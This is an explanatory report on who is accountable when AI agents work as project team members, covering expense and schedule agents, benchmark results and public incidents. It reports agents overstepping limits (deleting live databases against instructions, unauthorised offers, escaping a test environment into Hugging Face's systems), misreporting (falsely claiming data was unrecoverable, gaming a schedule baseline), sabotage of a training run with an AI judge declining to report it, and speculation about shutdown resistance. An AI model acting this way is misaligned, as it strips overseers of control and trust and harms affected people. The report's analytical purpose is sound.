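# Accountability when autonomous AI agents act as virtual team members in projects

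## What does it mean for an AI agent to be a member of a project team?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act in other computer systems as well as produce text. Some organisations now give agents a standing role in a project team, with defined tasks and access to the team's systems, which makes them virtual team members. For example, an agent that validates expenses reads the claims and receipts that team members submit, compares them with company policy, and passes or flags each claim. An agent that controls a schedule compares finished work with the plan, warns of delays and, where the company permits, moves dates or reassigns tasks. When people did these jobs, it was usually clear whom to ask about bad work. This is less clear when an agent does them, and the answer depends first on how project teams divide work and power among people.

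### Projects, and who does what in them

The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body that publishes a widely used guide to the field, defines a project in its lexicon as "a temporary endeavor undertaken to create a unique product, service, or result" (PMI, 2024). PMI's *Projects and The Project Lifecycle* lists constructing a building and developing a video game among its examples. Replacing payroll software also fits the definition, unlike running the payroll every month.

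Accountability is harder in projects because they end. Herrera's *Evolution of "Project" Definition* opened a discussion among practitioners about the newest edition of PMI's guide, which puts more weight on the value a project delivers. One of them, Thomas Walenta, objected that value appears when people use the product, after the project is over and its team is no longer accountable for anything. It is then unclear who is accountable, and much the same problem arises when an agent stays connected to company systems after its team has dispersed.

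Three parties matter most while the project runs. The sponsor, usually a senior leader, provides money and support and is accountable for enabling success. The project manager leads the team, and the team does the work. The manager's authority comes from the project charter, a document in which the sponsor authorises the project and lets the manager use the organisation's resources for it. In some organisations the manager has full authority to assign work. In others the manager shares that authority with department heads, or has little of it and so can pass little on to an agent.

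According to PMI's guide to project sponsorship, sponsors keep for themselves the decisions to authorise, continue, change or stop a project. The University of Waterloo's *What is a project/program sponsor?* advises choosing as sponsor the most senior leader with a demonstrable interest in the result, in proportion to the project's risk and scope.

PMI sorts the work of managing a project into five process groups, which Anghel and Cioara (2026), in *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management*, apply to software projects. For the payroll replacement they would look roughly like this:

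- **Initiating.** The sponsor and manager settle what the project is for, what it covers and who has a stake in it.
- **Planning.** The manager draws up the schedule and budget, allocates people and assesses risks.
- **Executing.** The team configures the new software, moves the data and tests the result.
- **Monitoring and controlling.** The manager measures progress against the baseline, meaning the approved version of the plan, and responds to deviations.
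- **Closing.** The team hands over the system, and the manager evaluates the outcome and records lessons.

Monitoring usually runs alongside executing, and software teams often cycle through all the groups repeatedly, so these are not strict stages. A common monitoring measure is the schedule performance index, which is the budgeted value of the work done divided by the budgeted value of the work planned to date. If the plan called for $200,000 of work by the end of March and the team has finished $170,000 worth, the index is 0.85 and the project is behind schedule.

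### Chatbots, fixed rules and agents

Companies automated expense checks long before AI agents existed. A programmer writes a rule, such as requiring a receipt for any claim above $75, and the software applies it identically to every claim. The software can't handle a restaurant bill that combines a client's meal with the employee's unless someone wrote a rule for that case in advance. A chatbot can interpret the bill and explain what the policy requires, but a person has to act on the answer.

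An agent combines that ability to interpret messy material with access to other systems. Without following a scripted sequence, it might open the claim, look up the trip in the booking system, find that the hotel dates do not match, email the employee for an explanation and mark the claim as passed once it receives a satisfactory reply. BCG (2026), a consulting firm, describes agents as tools that act autonomously with minimal human oversight. That description would arguably also cover a thermostat, so the definition should include taking several steps and having access to other systems.

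The same model can be a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software it is connected to. Anghel and Cioara describe Kanban-MCP, software that lets an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude manage tasks, labels and comments directly on a team's planning board. Installing it doesn't change the model, but the model's output, previously text for a person to read, now alters the project's records.

This flexibility has a drawback. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, a report from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), points out that a company owns an agent as it owns a tool but must supervise it much as it would a worker, because its outputs can be unpredictable.

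### Three ways to place agents in a project

Anghel and Cioara, computer scientists at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca, searched for research on generative AI in IT project management and narrowed 242 records to 30 papers. Ten of these concern monitoring and controlling, eight concern planning, and only one is mainly about executing. Most of the papers test a model with prompts alone, and few involve agents. Anghel and Cioara also describe three possible arrangements as directions for research, not as common practice.

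In one arrangement, each agent serves a process group. A planning agent would draft the schedule, budget and risk register for people to review and approve. An executing agent would have more freedom. It could assign work based on availability and skills, clear minor obstacles and escalate only the issues that need a manager's judgement. A monitoring agent would watch for deviations from the baseline, diagnose their causes and suggest remedies. The schedule-control agent fits here, although if it reassigns people, it is also doing an executing agent's work.

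Another arrangement makes agents virtual team members in the strict sense by giving each one a job title. Anghel and Cioara imagine agents acting as business analyst, technical lead or risk manager, each watching its own part of the project and either making recommendations or taking automated actions. They also propose a project sponsor agent, which would assess whether the project is still viable and flag issues that need top-level intervention. This role is the least convincing if the title is taken literally. PMI's sponsorship guide implies that such an agent would be an analyst working for the sponsor, since it holds that sponsors have accountabilities they cannot delegate without weakening governance, and that AI changes how decisions are informed but not who is accountable for them.

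The remaining arrangement is a network containing both kinds of agent, with an orchestrator agent between them and the human project manager. The orchestrator would:

1. take the manager's directions and break the project's objectives into subtasks;
2. route each subtask to a suitable agent;
3. keep a current picture of the whole project and resolve conflicts between agents;
4. bring decisions that need human oversight back to the manager.

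All the agents would read from and write to a shared store of project information, with a log of their interactions. Anghel and Cioara want humans to remain accountable for strategic and ethical judgements. They write that this requires clear rules on decision authority, escalation and approval thresholds, but they do not supply those rules. The orchestrator does not remove the need for them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers who study multi-agent systems, observes that connecting agents and tools does not by itself establish who is responsible for a subtask, or what should happen when one participant cannot deliver.

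The evidence for all this is thin. Among the 30 papers in Anghel and Cioara's review, the closest to a test of role-based agents is a simulation by Cinkusz and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played roles such as product owner and system architect. Task completion times and the coherence of communication improved, but no real project depended on the outcome. Many of the models in the sample are several generations old, so the review probably understates what agents can do. The review also offers little evidence on how a mixed team would divide blame.

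### Responsibility, accountability, authority and liability

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. Accountability is the duty to answer for a result, which means explaining it and bearing the consequences. In PMI's lexicon, a plan can delegate responsibility to an "assigned resource", a phrase loose enough to cover software, whereas accountability is individual and not shared. (PMI is not entirely consistent about this, since it also allows the sponsor to be a group.)

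Authority is the power to decide or act, and delegated authority is that power when one party grants it to another within stated limits. Responsibility does not automatically bring authority. For example, an assistant may be responsible for preparing purchase orders but have no power to sign them. With AI agents, the limits often go unstated. Mirsky and colleagues note that the allocation of authority is often much less explicit than the outcome the user asked for. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to organise a busy week. The user might be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, yet the request does not cover either action.

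Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. It follows from law and contract, whatever a company writes in its internal documents.

Project teams commonly record the first two of these duties in a RACI chart, a grid that marks who is responsible (R), accountable (A), consulted (C) and informed (I) for each activity. Suppose an engineer on the payroll project claims $480 for a hotel. The company has an expense agent, and its finance manager is the agent owner, the named person who answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results. A reasonable chart for the claim would be:

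| Step | Engineer | Expense agent | Project manager | Finance manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the claim and receipt | R, A | I | – | – |
| Check the claim against policy | C | R | I | A |
| Approve or reject the claim | I | C | R, A | – |
| Pay the claim | I | – | I | R, A |

Every row has exactly one A, and none is in the agent's column. If the agent passes a forged receipt, the finance manager has to explain why the check failed and fix it, and the project manager has to explain the approval. The chart also prevents the engineer from approving their own claim. This follows segregation of duties, the rule that no single party may both initiate and approve a transaction.

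Now suppose the company lets the agent approve claims under $500 on its own. For the hotel claim, the R for approval moves to the agent, and the A stays with the project manager. After this small edit, the project manager answers for a decision that the agent made without anyone looking at it. This raises the question of what that accountability amounts to if the manager could neither see the claim nor stop the payment.

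A RACI chart doesn't show what authority an AI agent has on a project team. The same R, for "responsible", could describe an agent that recommends approval and an agent that grants it. Limits on the agent's authority, such as a $500 limit, and the list of systems it can reach would have to be recorded elsewhere.

### A teammate in name or in power

Use of agents has grown quickly, though the surveys measure somewhat different things. Ransbotham and colleagues surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025 and reported that 35% of organisations had adopted agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and acts with some independence, and that another 44% planned to deploy it soon. BCG (2025), announcing the same results, made the weaker claim that the 35% were "already exploring" the technology.

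In BCG's 2026 survey of close to 12,000 employees, managers and leaders, 30% said their organisations had integrated agents into workflows, up from 13% a year earlier, and another 50% reported experiments or pilots. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% the year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures include many kinds of agents, such as those that write software, so the share of organisations with an agent in a standing project role is presumably lower.

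Viewing AI as a coworker is more common than giving it the power to act. In the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 76% of respondents said they view agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. Yet only 11% said that AI currently acts as a colleague in their organisation, compared with 26% who said it acts as an assistant. Only 10% agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 14% that they work independently from humans. (Respondents expected these two figures to reach 35% and 39% within three years.) The questions are not fully comparable, since some concern agents and others AI in general. Still, the 76% seems to reflect how executives think of the technology, while the 10% seems closer to what they have allowed it to do.

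Those answers date from early 2025, and agent use has since risen. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a poll of 1,667 senior executives, conducted between April and June 2026, in which 48% said that agents act across workflows. Acting across workflows is not the same as having authority to decide, so the 48% cannot be read as a rise from the earlier 10%. In the same poll, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, which found that most organisations still limit their agents' autonomy, meaning how far an agent may go before a person must take part.

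The coworker label is defensible. MIT Sloan's *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues* argues that companies will need to manage AI as part of how teams and processes operate, and Ransbotham and colleagues recommend that someone take charge of onboarding, evaluating, retraining and retiring agents, as a personnel department does for people. A company that thinks of its expense agent as a new hire may be more likely to check its work. Dunham (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that some companies go further and put agents on the organisation chart.

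Calling an AI agent a team member grants it no authority and makes nobody accountable. Two companies might both list a "scheduler" on a project team. At one, the agent can read the schedule and post a warning when the performance index falls below 0.9. At the other, it can move people between tasks and change dates, perhaps even in the baseline, which under PMI's definitions should change only through formal review and approval. A mistake by the first agent wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a mistake by the second could send a contractor to the wrong site. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) suggests that future charts could track system access and spending authority, which would show this difference, unlike a job title. Half of the respondents to BCG's 2026 survey said that their companies lack clear governance for managing teams of people and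 AI.

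## What project work do agents do, and where do they go wrong?

Validating expenses and controlling a schedule are mainly comparison tasks, and an agent can stop after comparing and tell a person what it found. If the finding is wrong, the person can still catch the error before it has any effect. The person has less chance to do so, or none, once the agent writes to a system, sends a message or moves money, and in both jobs the agent takes such actions earlier than the job title suggests.

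### Checking an expense claim

Suppose the engineer on the payroll project submits the $480 hotel claim from the earlier example. The agent handles the claim in four steps, and at each one it can go from advising to acting.

| Step | What the agent does | Where advice becomes action |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipt | Extracts the hotel's name, the dates, the currency and the total | It writes these values into the claim |
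| Match the claim | Finds the person, the trip, the project and the budget line | It charges $480 to that budget line |
| Test against policy | Checks the nightly limit, the receipt and any earlier claim for the same stay | It emails the engineer to ask for an explanation |
| Decide | Recommends approving, rejecting or holding the claim | It sets the claim's status itself |

Existing products fall at different points in this table. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists business agents, several of which handle expenses. Two of them give advice by checking an expense report before the employee submits it and recommending corrections. Another creates expense entries from receipts and fills in missing details from map data and trip itineraries. That agent already writes to the company's records, but it doesn't approve anything.

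Mistakes in matching are easy to miss because the total stays right. If the agent charges the hotel to the wrong project, the company still pays the correct amount to the correct person, so the finance manager has no obvious reason to look. But the payroll project's travel budget appears to have $480 more left than it does, and the manager of the project that was charged has to explain an overspend.

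Parts of the policy test don't need an agent, since fixed rules already cover missing receipts and spending limits. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) found no advantage for agents over strong fixed rules in exploratory tests on synthetic Brazilian tax filings. It therefore seems sensible to run the rules on every claim first and use the agent only for what the rules can't interpret.

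The three possible decisions also have different consequences when they are wrong. A wrong approval costs the company $480, which it may be able to recover from the engineer. A wrong rejection leaves the engineer unreimbursed. A hold is the easiest to reverse, but an agent that holds every doubtful claim returns most of the work to the finance manager.

Whether an agent's approval is advice depends on what happens next. If a clerk looks at each approved claim before paying it, the agent has only made a recommendation, but if the payment system pays every approved claim overnight, the agent has in effect spent the money.

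A single task can also take hundreds of steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary office software, includes a task in which the agent files an expense report as the claimant. In one run, the agent found the travel policy at step 9 and went through emailed receipts in steps 10 to 97. It opened a previous report at step 139 to get identifiers that appeared nowhere else, and checked the charges against bank records at step 249. It began filling in the form around step 290, and by step 492 it had submitted a report with five expense lines and three attached documents. A reviewer who sees only the finished report would have to reopen the receipts and bank records to find out whether the agent had misread something at step 50.

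### Controlling a schedule

The schedule agent starts from the schedule performance index, which compares planned value, the budget of the work due by a given date, with earned value, the budget of the work that the team has finished. For the payroll project at the end of April, the figures might be:

| Work | Planned value | Share finished | Earned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configure the software | $190,000 | 100% | $190,000 |
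| Move employee records | $140,000 | 70% | $98,000 |
| Write training material | $90,000 | 100% | $90,000 |
| Total | $420,000 | | $378,000 |

Dividing earned value by planned value gives the index:

378,000 / 420,000 = 0.90

The team has finished 90 cents' worth of work for every dollar's worth in the plan. The shortfall is $42,000, all of it in the employee records. (An agent with instructions to warn the manager when the index falls below 0.9 would stay silent here, since 0.90 is not below 0.9.)

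A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic, but the agent can also search for the cause. It might read the comments on the records tasks and discover that the engineers are waiting for a payroll clerk to confirm old entries, and that her department has assigned her to year-end work. Posting that finding on the project board would be advice. The agent could also write to her manager to ask for more of the clerk's time. That would commit the project to a request the project manager never made, even though it looks like advice. Reassigning an analyst or postponing the company's switch to the new software is plainly action.

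Changing the baseline is the most dangerous of these powers. If the agent moves $42,000 of records work from April to May in the baseline, planned value for April drops to $378,000 and the index returns to 1.00, even though no employee record has moved. An agent with write access to the baseline and the goal of keeping the index above 0.9 could do this without intending to deceive. This is a good practical reason for PMI's rule that baselines change only through formal approval.

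The index can mislead even when nobody changes the baseline. It relies on the team's estimates of how much is finished. If the records are really 50% done, earned value is $350,000 and the index is 0.83. It also treats all work as interchangeable. If the team does $42,000 of May's training work early, the index is 1.00 in April, even though the records are just as late. A good human scheduler would check which tasks the go-live date depends on, and an agent should do the same before it reports that a project is on time.

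The inputs may be getting worse as teams adopt AI. Project managers in *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) reported less visibility into work that team members do through language models, which made monitoring and control harder. One participant described having to make decisions without being able to predict how AI use would affect deadlines, quality or rework. This is testimony from a handful of people, but the problem is plausible because a task that an AI tool appears to have finished in an hour may need rework a week later, and earned value will have counted it as complete in the meantime.

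Researchers disagree about how much of this work to hand over to agents. Assalaarachchi, Masood and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Software Project Management*, propose an AI "junior project manager" whose freedom depends on each task's complexity and risk. They would give it the most freedom with meeting notes and reminders, but would still have the human manager review the results. For emails and reports, they suggest that the agent prepare drafts and consult the manager along the way. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) describes a much larger role, though only in simulation. At each decision point, a language model receives the project's status and a list of activities that could start immediately, then chooses which one to start. This repeats until the project ends. A bad choice in a simulation has no real consequences, so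 this kind of work provides little evidence about whether a company should let an agent reassign its staff.

Older evidence on planning supports the same conclusion. Anghel and Cioara describe a study in which Barcaui and colleagues compared a project plan from GPT-4 with one from a human manager. The model covered many planning items in a consistent format, while the human contributed more judgement about the particular situation. Newer models would surely write better plans, but that doesn't mean they would know what a particular company will tolerate.

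### CoworkerBench: a working day in someone else's company

Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) tested that skill directly in *CoworkerBench*. In each of 100 tasks, the agent works for one day in a small simulated organisation. It receives a job title, email, chat and calendar accounts, and a folder of material such as the firm's handbook. The agent starts without an assigned task and picks up work that is already in its inbox or arrives from colleagues during the day. The jobs span 60 occupations, including customer service, auditing and logistics.

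Language models play the 482 colleagues, each with a role, authority and goals. Ordinary code controls when a colleague can act and delivers the messages. The simulated clock advances 30 seconds each time the agent takes a turn, so a model does not miss deadlines just because it runs slowly. If a task's scripted events do not occur as written, the researchers discard the run.

The tasks include 566 checks on what the agent must or must not do, and 28.6% of them are prohibitions. Another language model grades the checks, and a run passes only if the agent passes all of them. The work is technically easy by design. The difficulty comes from dealing with other people, because the agent must work out whose approval it needs, what it may tell a customer, and when it should wait.

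One task puts the agent in charge of a television station's programme schedule on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to rebuild the schedule and inform the control room and the newsroom. An advertiser had bought time in the displaced show, and the agent may not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The best agent in the study passed every check in one of three attempts. In the other two, it rebuilt the schedule correctly but offered the advertiser a slot without approval, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer.

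Barres and colleagues ran eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 20 configurations. Each configuration attempted each task three times. The scores at each model's highest tested effort were:

| Model | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
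| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Astra 6 | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Hy4 | 32.3% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.0% | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 17.7% | 35.5% | 5.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13.7% | 28.0% | 3.0% |

The last column matters most for a standing role. An expense agent repeats the same kind of task every day, and a finance manager who sees it succeed once learns fairly little about how it will do on the next attempt. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed some runs and failed others on 34% of the tasks. The differences among the leaders are less certain than they appear in the table, because Astra 6.2's lead over Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

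Failures clustered in particular kinds of check. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks that they could meet alone with the material in front of them, and 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. Barres and colleagues also sorted the checks by what they demand, with some checks counting under more than one heading:

| What the checks demand | Checks | Average of eleven models | Three strongest configurations |
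|---|---|---|---|
| Do assigned work correctly | 167 | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| Keep people informed, including escalation | 266 | 81.7% | 91.1% |
| Be honest | 140 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| Respect authority and ownership | 182 | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Judge risk, including checking before acting | 83 | 70.4% | 85.7% |

Agents passed 81.7% of the 266 checks on informing people, but only 49 of those checks concern escalating a problem to whoever decides, so the figure is a loose guide to how well agents escalate. The last row is a better guide to how well they check before acting, since 49 of its 83 checks require this. Agents did worst at discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's confidence, passing 61.3% of those checks.

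The agents' specific mistakes are more useful for designing a role. Across all configurations, agents put their own judgement above that of the person entitled to decide in 309 failed checks. In 271, they gave in to pressure from someone without authority, and in 243 they promised something that another person had to approve. In 205, they refunded, approved or filed something based on a record they had not verified, which is the mistake a company should fear from an expense agent. In 154, they asked the right person but acted before the answer could arrive.

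Agents were also too passive. They waited past a known deadline in 573 failed checks and didn't tell someone who needed to know in 532. Telling agents to be more cautious would therefore probably prevent some failures and cause others.

Higher reasoning effort cut failures by 30% on checks that require an action, but by only 10% on checks that forbid one. A company that pays for higher effort should therefore expect its agent to finish more of the work, but not to become much better at leaving alone what belongs to someone else.

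Barres and colleagues had professionals take the agent's role, some with an AI assistant, and scored them on the same checks. The people passed 49% of the checks on authority, compared with 68% for the average agent and 90% for Astra 6.2. On judging risk, the people passed 56%, the average agent 62% and Astra 6.2 95%. The comparison favors the agents because the people were new to the company and had to work against a clock running eight times faster than real time. Employees who know their company would presumably do much better. Still, the results suggest that the tasks were hard and that the best agents have some ability to stay within their remit.

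Five of the models also read records of completed workdays, without seeing the list of checks, and judged whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed. They approved both of the days with the unauthorised advertising offer on every reading, and in many of their explanations they described the offer and endorsed it. A company that uses one agent to supervise another should therefore write down what the supervisor should look for.

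The benchmark could understate or overstate how well agents would do in real projects. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which may disadvantage those models and makes the tasks harder than a random sample of office work. Simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones. The grading model tended to be lenient, so true pass rates may be a little lower. Each task also lasts one day, whereas a virtual team member would have months to learn a team's habits or repeat a mistake.

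### Tests with ledgers and payments

Accounting tests come closer to the expense agent's work, and their results are less encouraging. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten fictional companies, each frozen at its month-end close, when accountants reconcile accounts and settle the period's figures. The 160 tasks include matching two sets of records and posting invoices, and agents had to find the relevant files. Nine models each attempted every task eight times.

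Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. Given eight attempts at each task, no model produced a fully correct answer at least once on more than 21.5% of tasks, or all eight times on more than 2.6%. Most of the annotated failures by the three best models were reasoning failures. Raising the spending limit per task helped only some models.

Those results are from July 2026, and models have improved since. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, now gives a top score of 71.5%. It uses 100 tasks rather than 160, so the rise from 56.4% is partly a change of test. Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. (Mercor produced both this benchmark and CoworkerBench. It also licenses task datasets, so it has some commercial interest in showing that agents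 have more to learn.)

These jobs are harder than checking a hotel receipt, so 2.6% is not a good estimate of an expense agent's reliability. The gap between partial and complete success applies more broadly, because a reconciliation that meets 11 of 14 criteria can look finished to the manager who signs it.

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when a system's reply is unclear. They gave 24 synthetic tasks, including expense review and invoice matching, to 15 models that anyone can download and run. In the 12 tasks that require changing a record, they sometimes made the system return an ambiguous status after the agent's first attempt. The change had gone through in half of these cases, so a careful agent would check the record before doing anything else.

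In 235 of the 310 cases where an agent received the ambiguous reply, it neither successfully checked the affected record nor successfully retried. When the change had gone through, agents completed 67 of 180 tasks, about the same as the 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When the change had not gone through, they completed 14. The agents seem to have mostly assumed success, which would leave an engineer waiting for a reimbursement that the agent had reported as done. Under normal conditions, the two best models completed 22 of the 24 tasks and three models completed none, so stronger commercial models might well do better.

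Zhu and colleagues also found two expense-review runs in which an agent justified a decision with a policy clause that did not apply to the claim. Their original scoring program accepted both, but a second, separately written program caught them, which shows that an automated check can miss a plausible but wrong reason, just as a busy manager can.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of paying twice. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents a digital wallet for buying financial data and compared their spending with the payment records. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 encounters. An agent could still produce a correct analysis after paying twice, so a client who looked only at the answer would not notice. Expense fraud often takes the same form, with one receipt submitted in two claims. A fixed rule that compares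 each payment with earlier ones should work well against this mistake.

### Failures on real systems

Public failures tell us about something that benchmarks mostly leave out, which is what companies had allowed their agents to do.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The agent was technically able to change the live system, and the ban on changes existed only in its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised a refund. The company then separated development databases from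 live ones and introduced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. After the report was published in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The tool only produced text and had no authority to act, so restricting its access would not have helped. The report needed a person to check its references before delivery, and no one did. Deloitte was fairly clearly accountable, because the government had hired it and its name was on the report.

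Cases from 2026 look more like Replit's. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a case from July in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions. This seems right, since an agent without permission to delete live data could make the same mistake without destroying anything live.

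In both cases the agent generated a message that accepted blame and gave some explanation, but the people whose data was gone had to bear the loss and repair it.

*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an agent had deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition show. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and nobody was supervising it. The backup reportedly failed as well, and the show lost its release date. Both outlets are cautious about the cause, and a production company might rather blame an agent than its own backup routine. Whatever the cause, the agent didn't need permission to delete finished work, and the team needed a second copy that it had tested.

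Supervising the agent as it acted would have helped less than it seems, because nine seconds is too short for most people to read a warning and react. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 400 a second. When agents can act this quickly, a company has to set limits before they start.

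*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

The public record is also skewed towards spectacular deletions. None of these cases involves an agent wrongly approving a hotel bill or assigning a task to the wrong person. Companies have little reason to publish such small mistakes, and many may not know about their own. These mistakes may be much more common than deleted databases.

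## Can an AI agent be accountable, and if not, who is?

After some of the deletions described above, the agent generated a message accepting the blame. But being accountable means answering for the result, explaining it and bearing the consequences, and an agent can do only some of this.

A wrongly approved expense claim is a good test case. Suppose the engineer on the payroll project pays $480 for a hotel, cancels and gets a refund, but still submits the original receipt. The company lets its expense agent approve claims under $500 on its own. The agent approves the claim, the payment system pays it overnight, and an auditor discovers the refund three months later.

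### What an agent can and cannot do

Being accountable for a result means owing an explanation to someone entitled to demand one, and that duty has to last until the demand comes. An AI agent can reply to an auditor's questions, but by then the company may have switched to another model, and the agent may have no memory of the claim being audited. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a call to a language model often carries nothing over from earlier calls unless developers build in continuity, usually in the surrounding software. The auditor might therefore as well read the logs directly instead of questioning the agent.

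The agent does better at explaining. It can list the checks it ran and cite the policy clause it applied, but that account may not match what actually produced the approval. Zhu and colleagues found expense reviews that cited a clause irrelevant to the claim, and Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he could not restore his data. People also give mistaken or dishonest explanations of what they did, so the difference is one of degree. An auditor should check either kind of explanation against the records.

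An agent can't bear consequences. The company can retrain it, narrow its permissions or switch it off, but the agent has no salary, career or professional standing to lose. Giving the agent a budget and deducting $480 from it would only move the company's own money around. This holds whether or not AI systems are conscious, and DeBardeleben takes no position on that question.

### Accountability asymmetry

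DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks this missing stake matters well before anything goes wrong. When an institution gives a person authority, it relies partly on what that person stands to lose. An employee tempted to approve a friend's claim without proper checks knows that an auditor may find it later, which is a reason to be careful when deciding. With an agent, the consequences come afterwards and fall on others, such as the agent owner, the company or the vendor. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

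His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could make the simulation finish by accepting larger numerical errors or by dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem. Either change would complete the task but hide evidence the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk discipline. Similarly, the schedule agent could restore the performance index to 1.00 by moving late work in the baseline.

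Predicting consequences better doesn't make an agent accountable because, in DeBardeleben's terms, it has no personal future to protect. An agent might correctly predict that a change will mislead the project manager and still make it, if its instructions or training reward a good index strongly enough.

He also distinguishes accountability from two things that people often offer in its place:

| | What it acts on | What it leaves open |
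|---|---|---|
| Alignment (training and controls that make a model behave as intended) | The model's behaviour | The model still has no stake in the result |
| Accountability | A person's decisions | It does not carry over to software |
| Liability | The company or vendor | It reaches the agent only through choices about how to deploy it |

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, taken over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that calling the agent rogue misplaces accountability,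 because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.

DeBardeleben accepts that building agents that care about their reputation or continued operation could in principle remove the asymmetry, but such an agent might resist shutdown or conceal its mistakes to keep its authority. For example, an expense agent might hide its wrong approvals, which would be worse than being indifferent to them.

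A more practical reply is that holding the company responsible is enough. We hold the people and organisations behind an aircraft's autopilot responsible, without expecting the autopilot itself to be accountable. DeBardeleben largely agrees but notes that a penalty comes too late to stop the payment. The company therefore needs controls that operate before the agent acts, and these should be stricter where the agent can do more damage or its actions are harder to undo.

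This seems right, although DeBardeleben argues from how institutions work and does not measure how much the fear of consequences improves conduct. He concedes that the pressure is often weak, and the engineer in the example submitted a false claim despite it. The CoworkerBench results tell us little about deterrence. The best agent, which had nothing to lose, respected other people's authority more often than the human participants did, but the participants had no real job at stake either.

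DeBardeleben recommends a form of segregation of duties, in which the process that proposes an action is never its only approver and auditor. A second AI model helps only if it is different enough to catch what the first one missed. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

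### The responsibility gap

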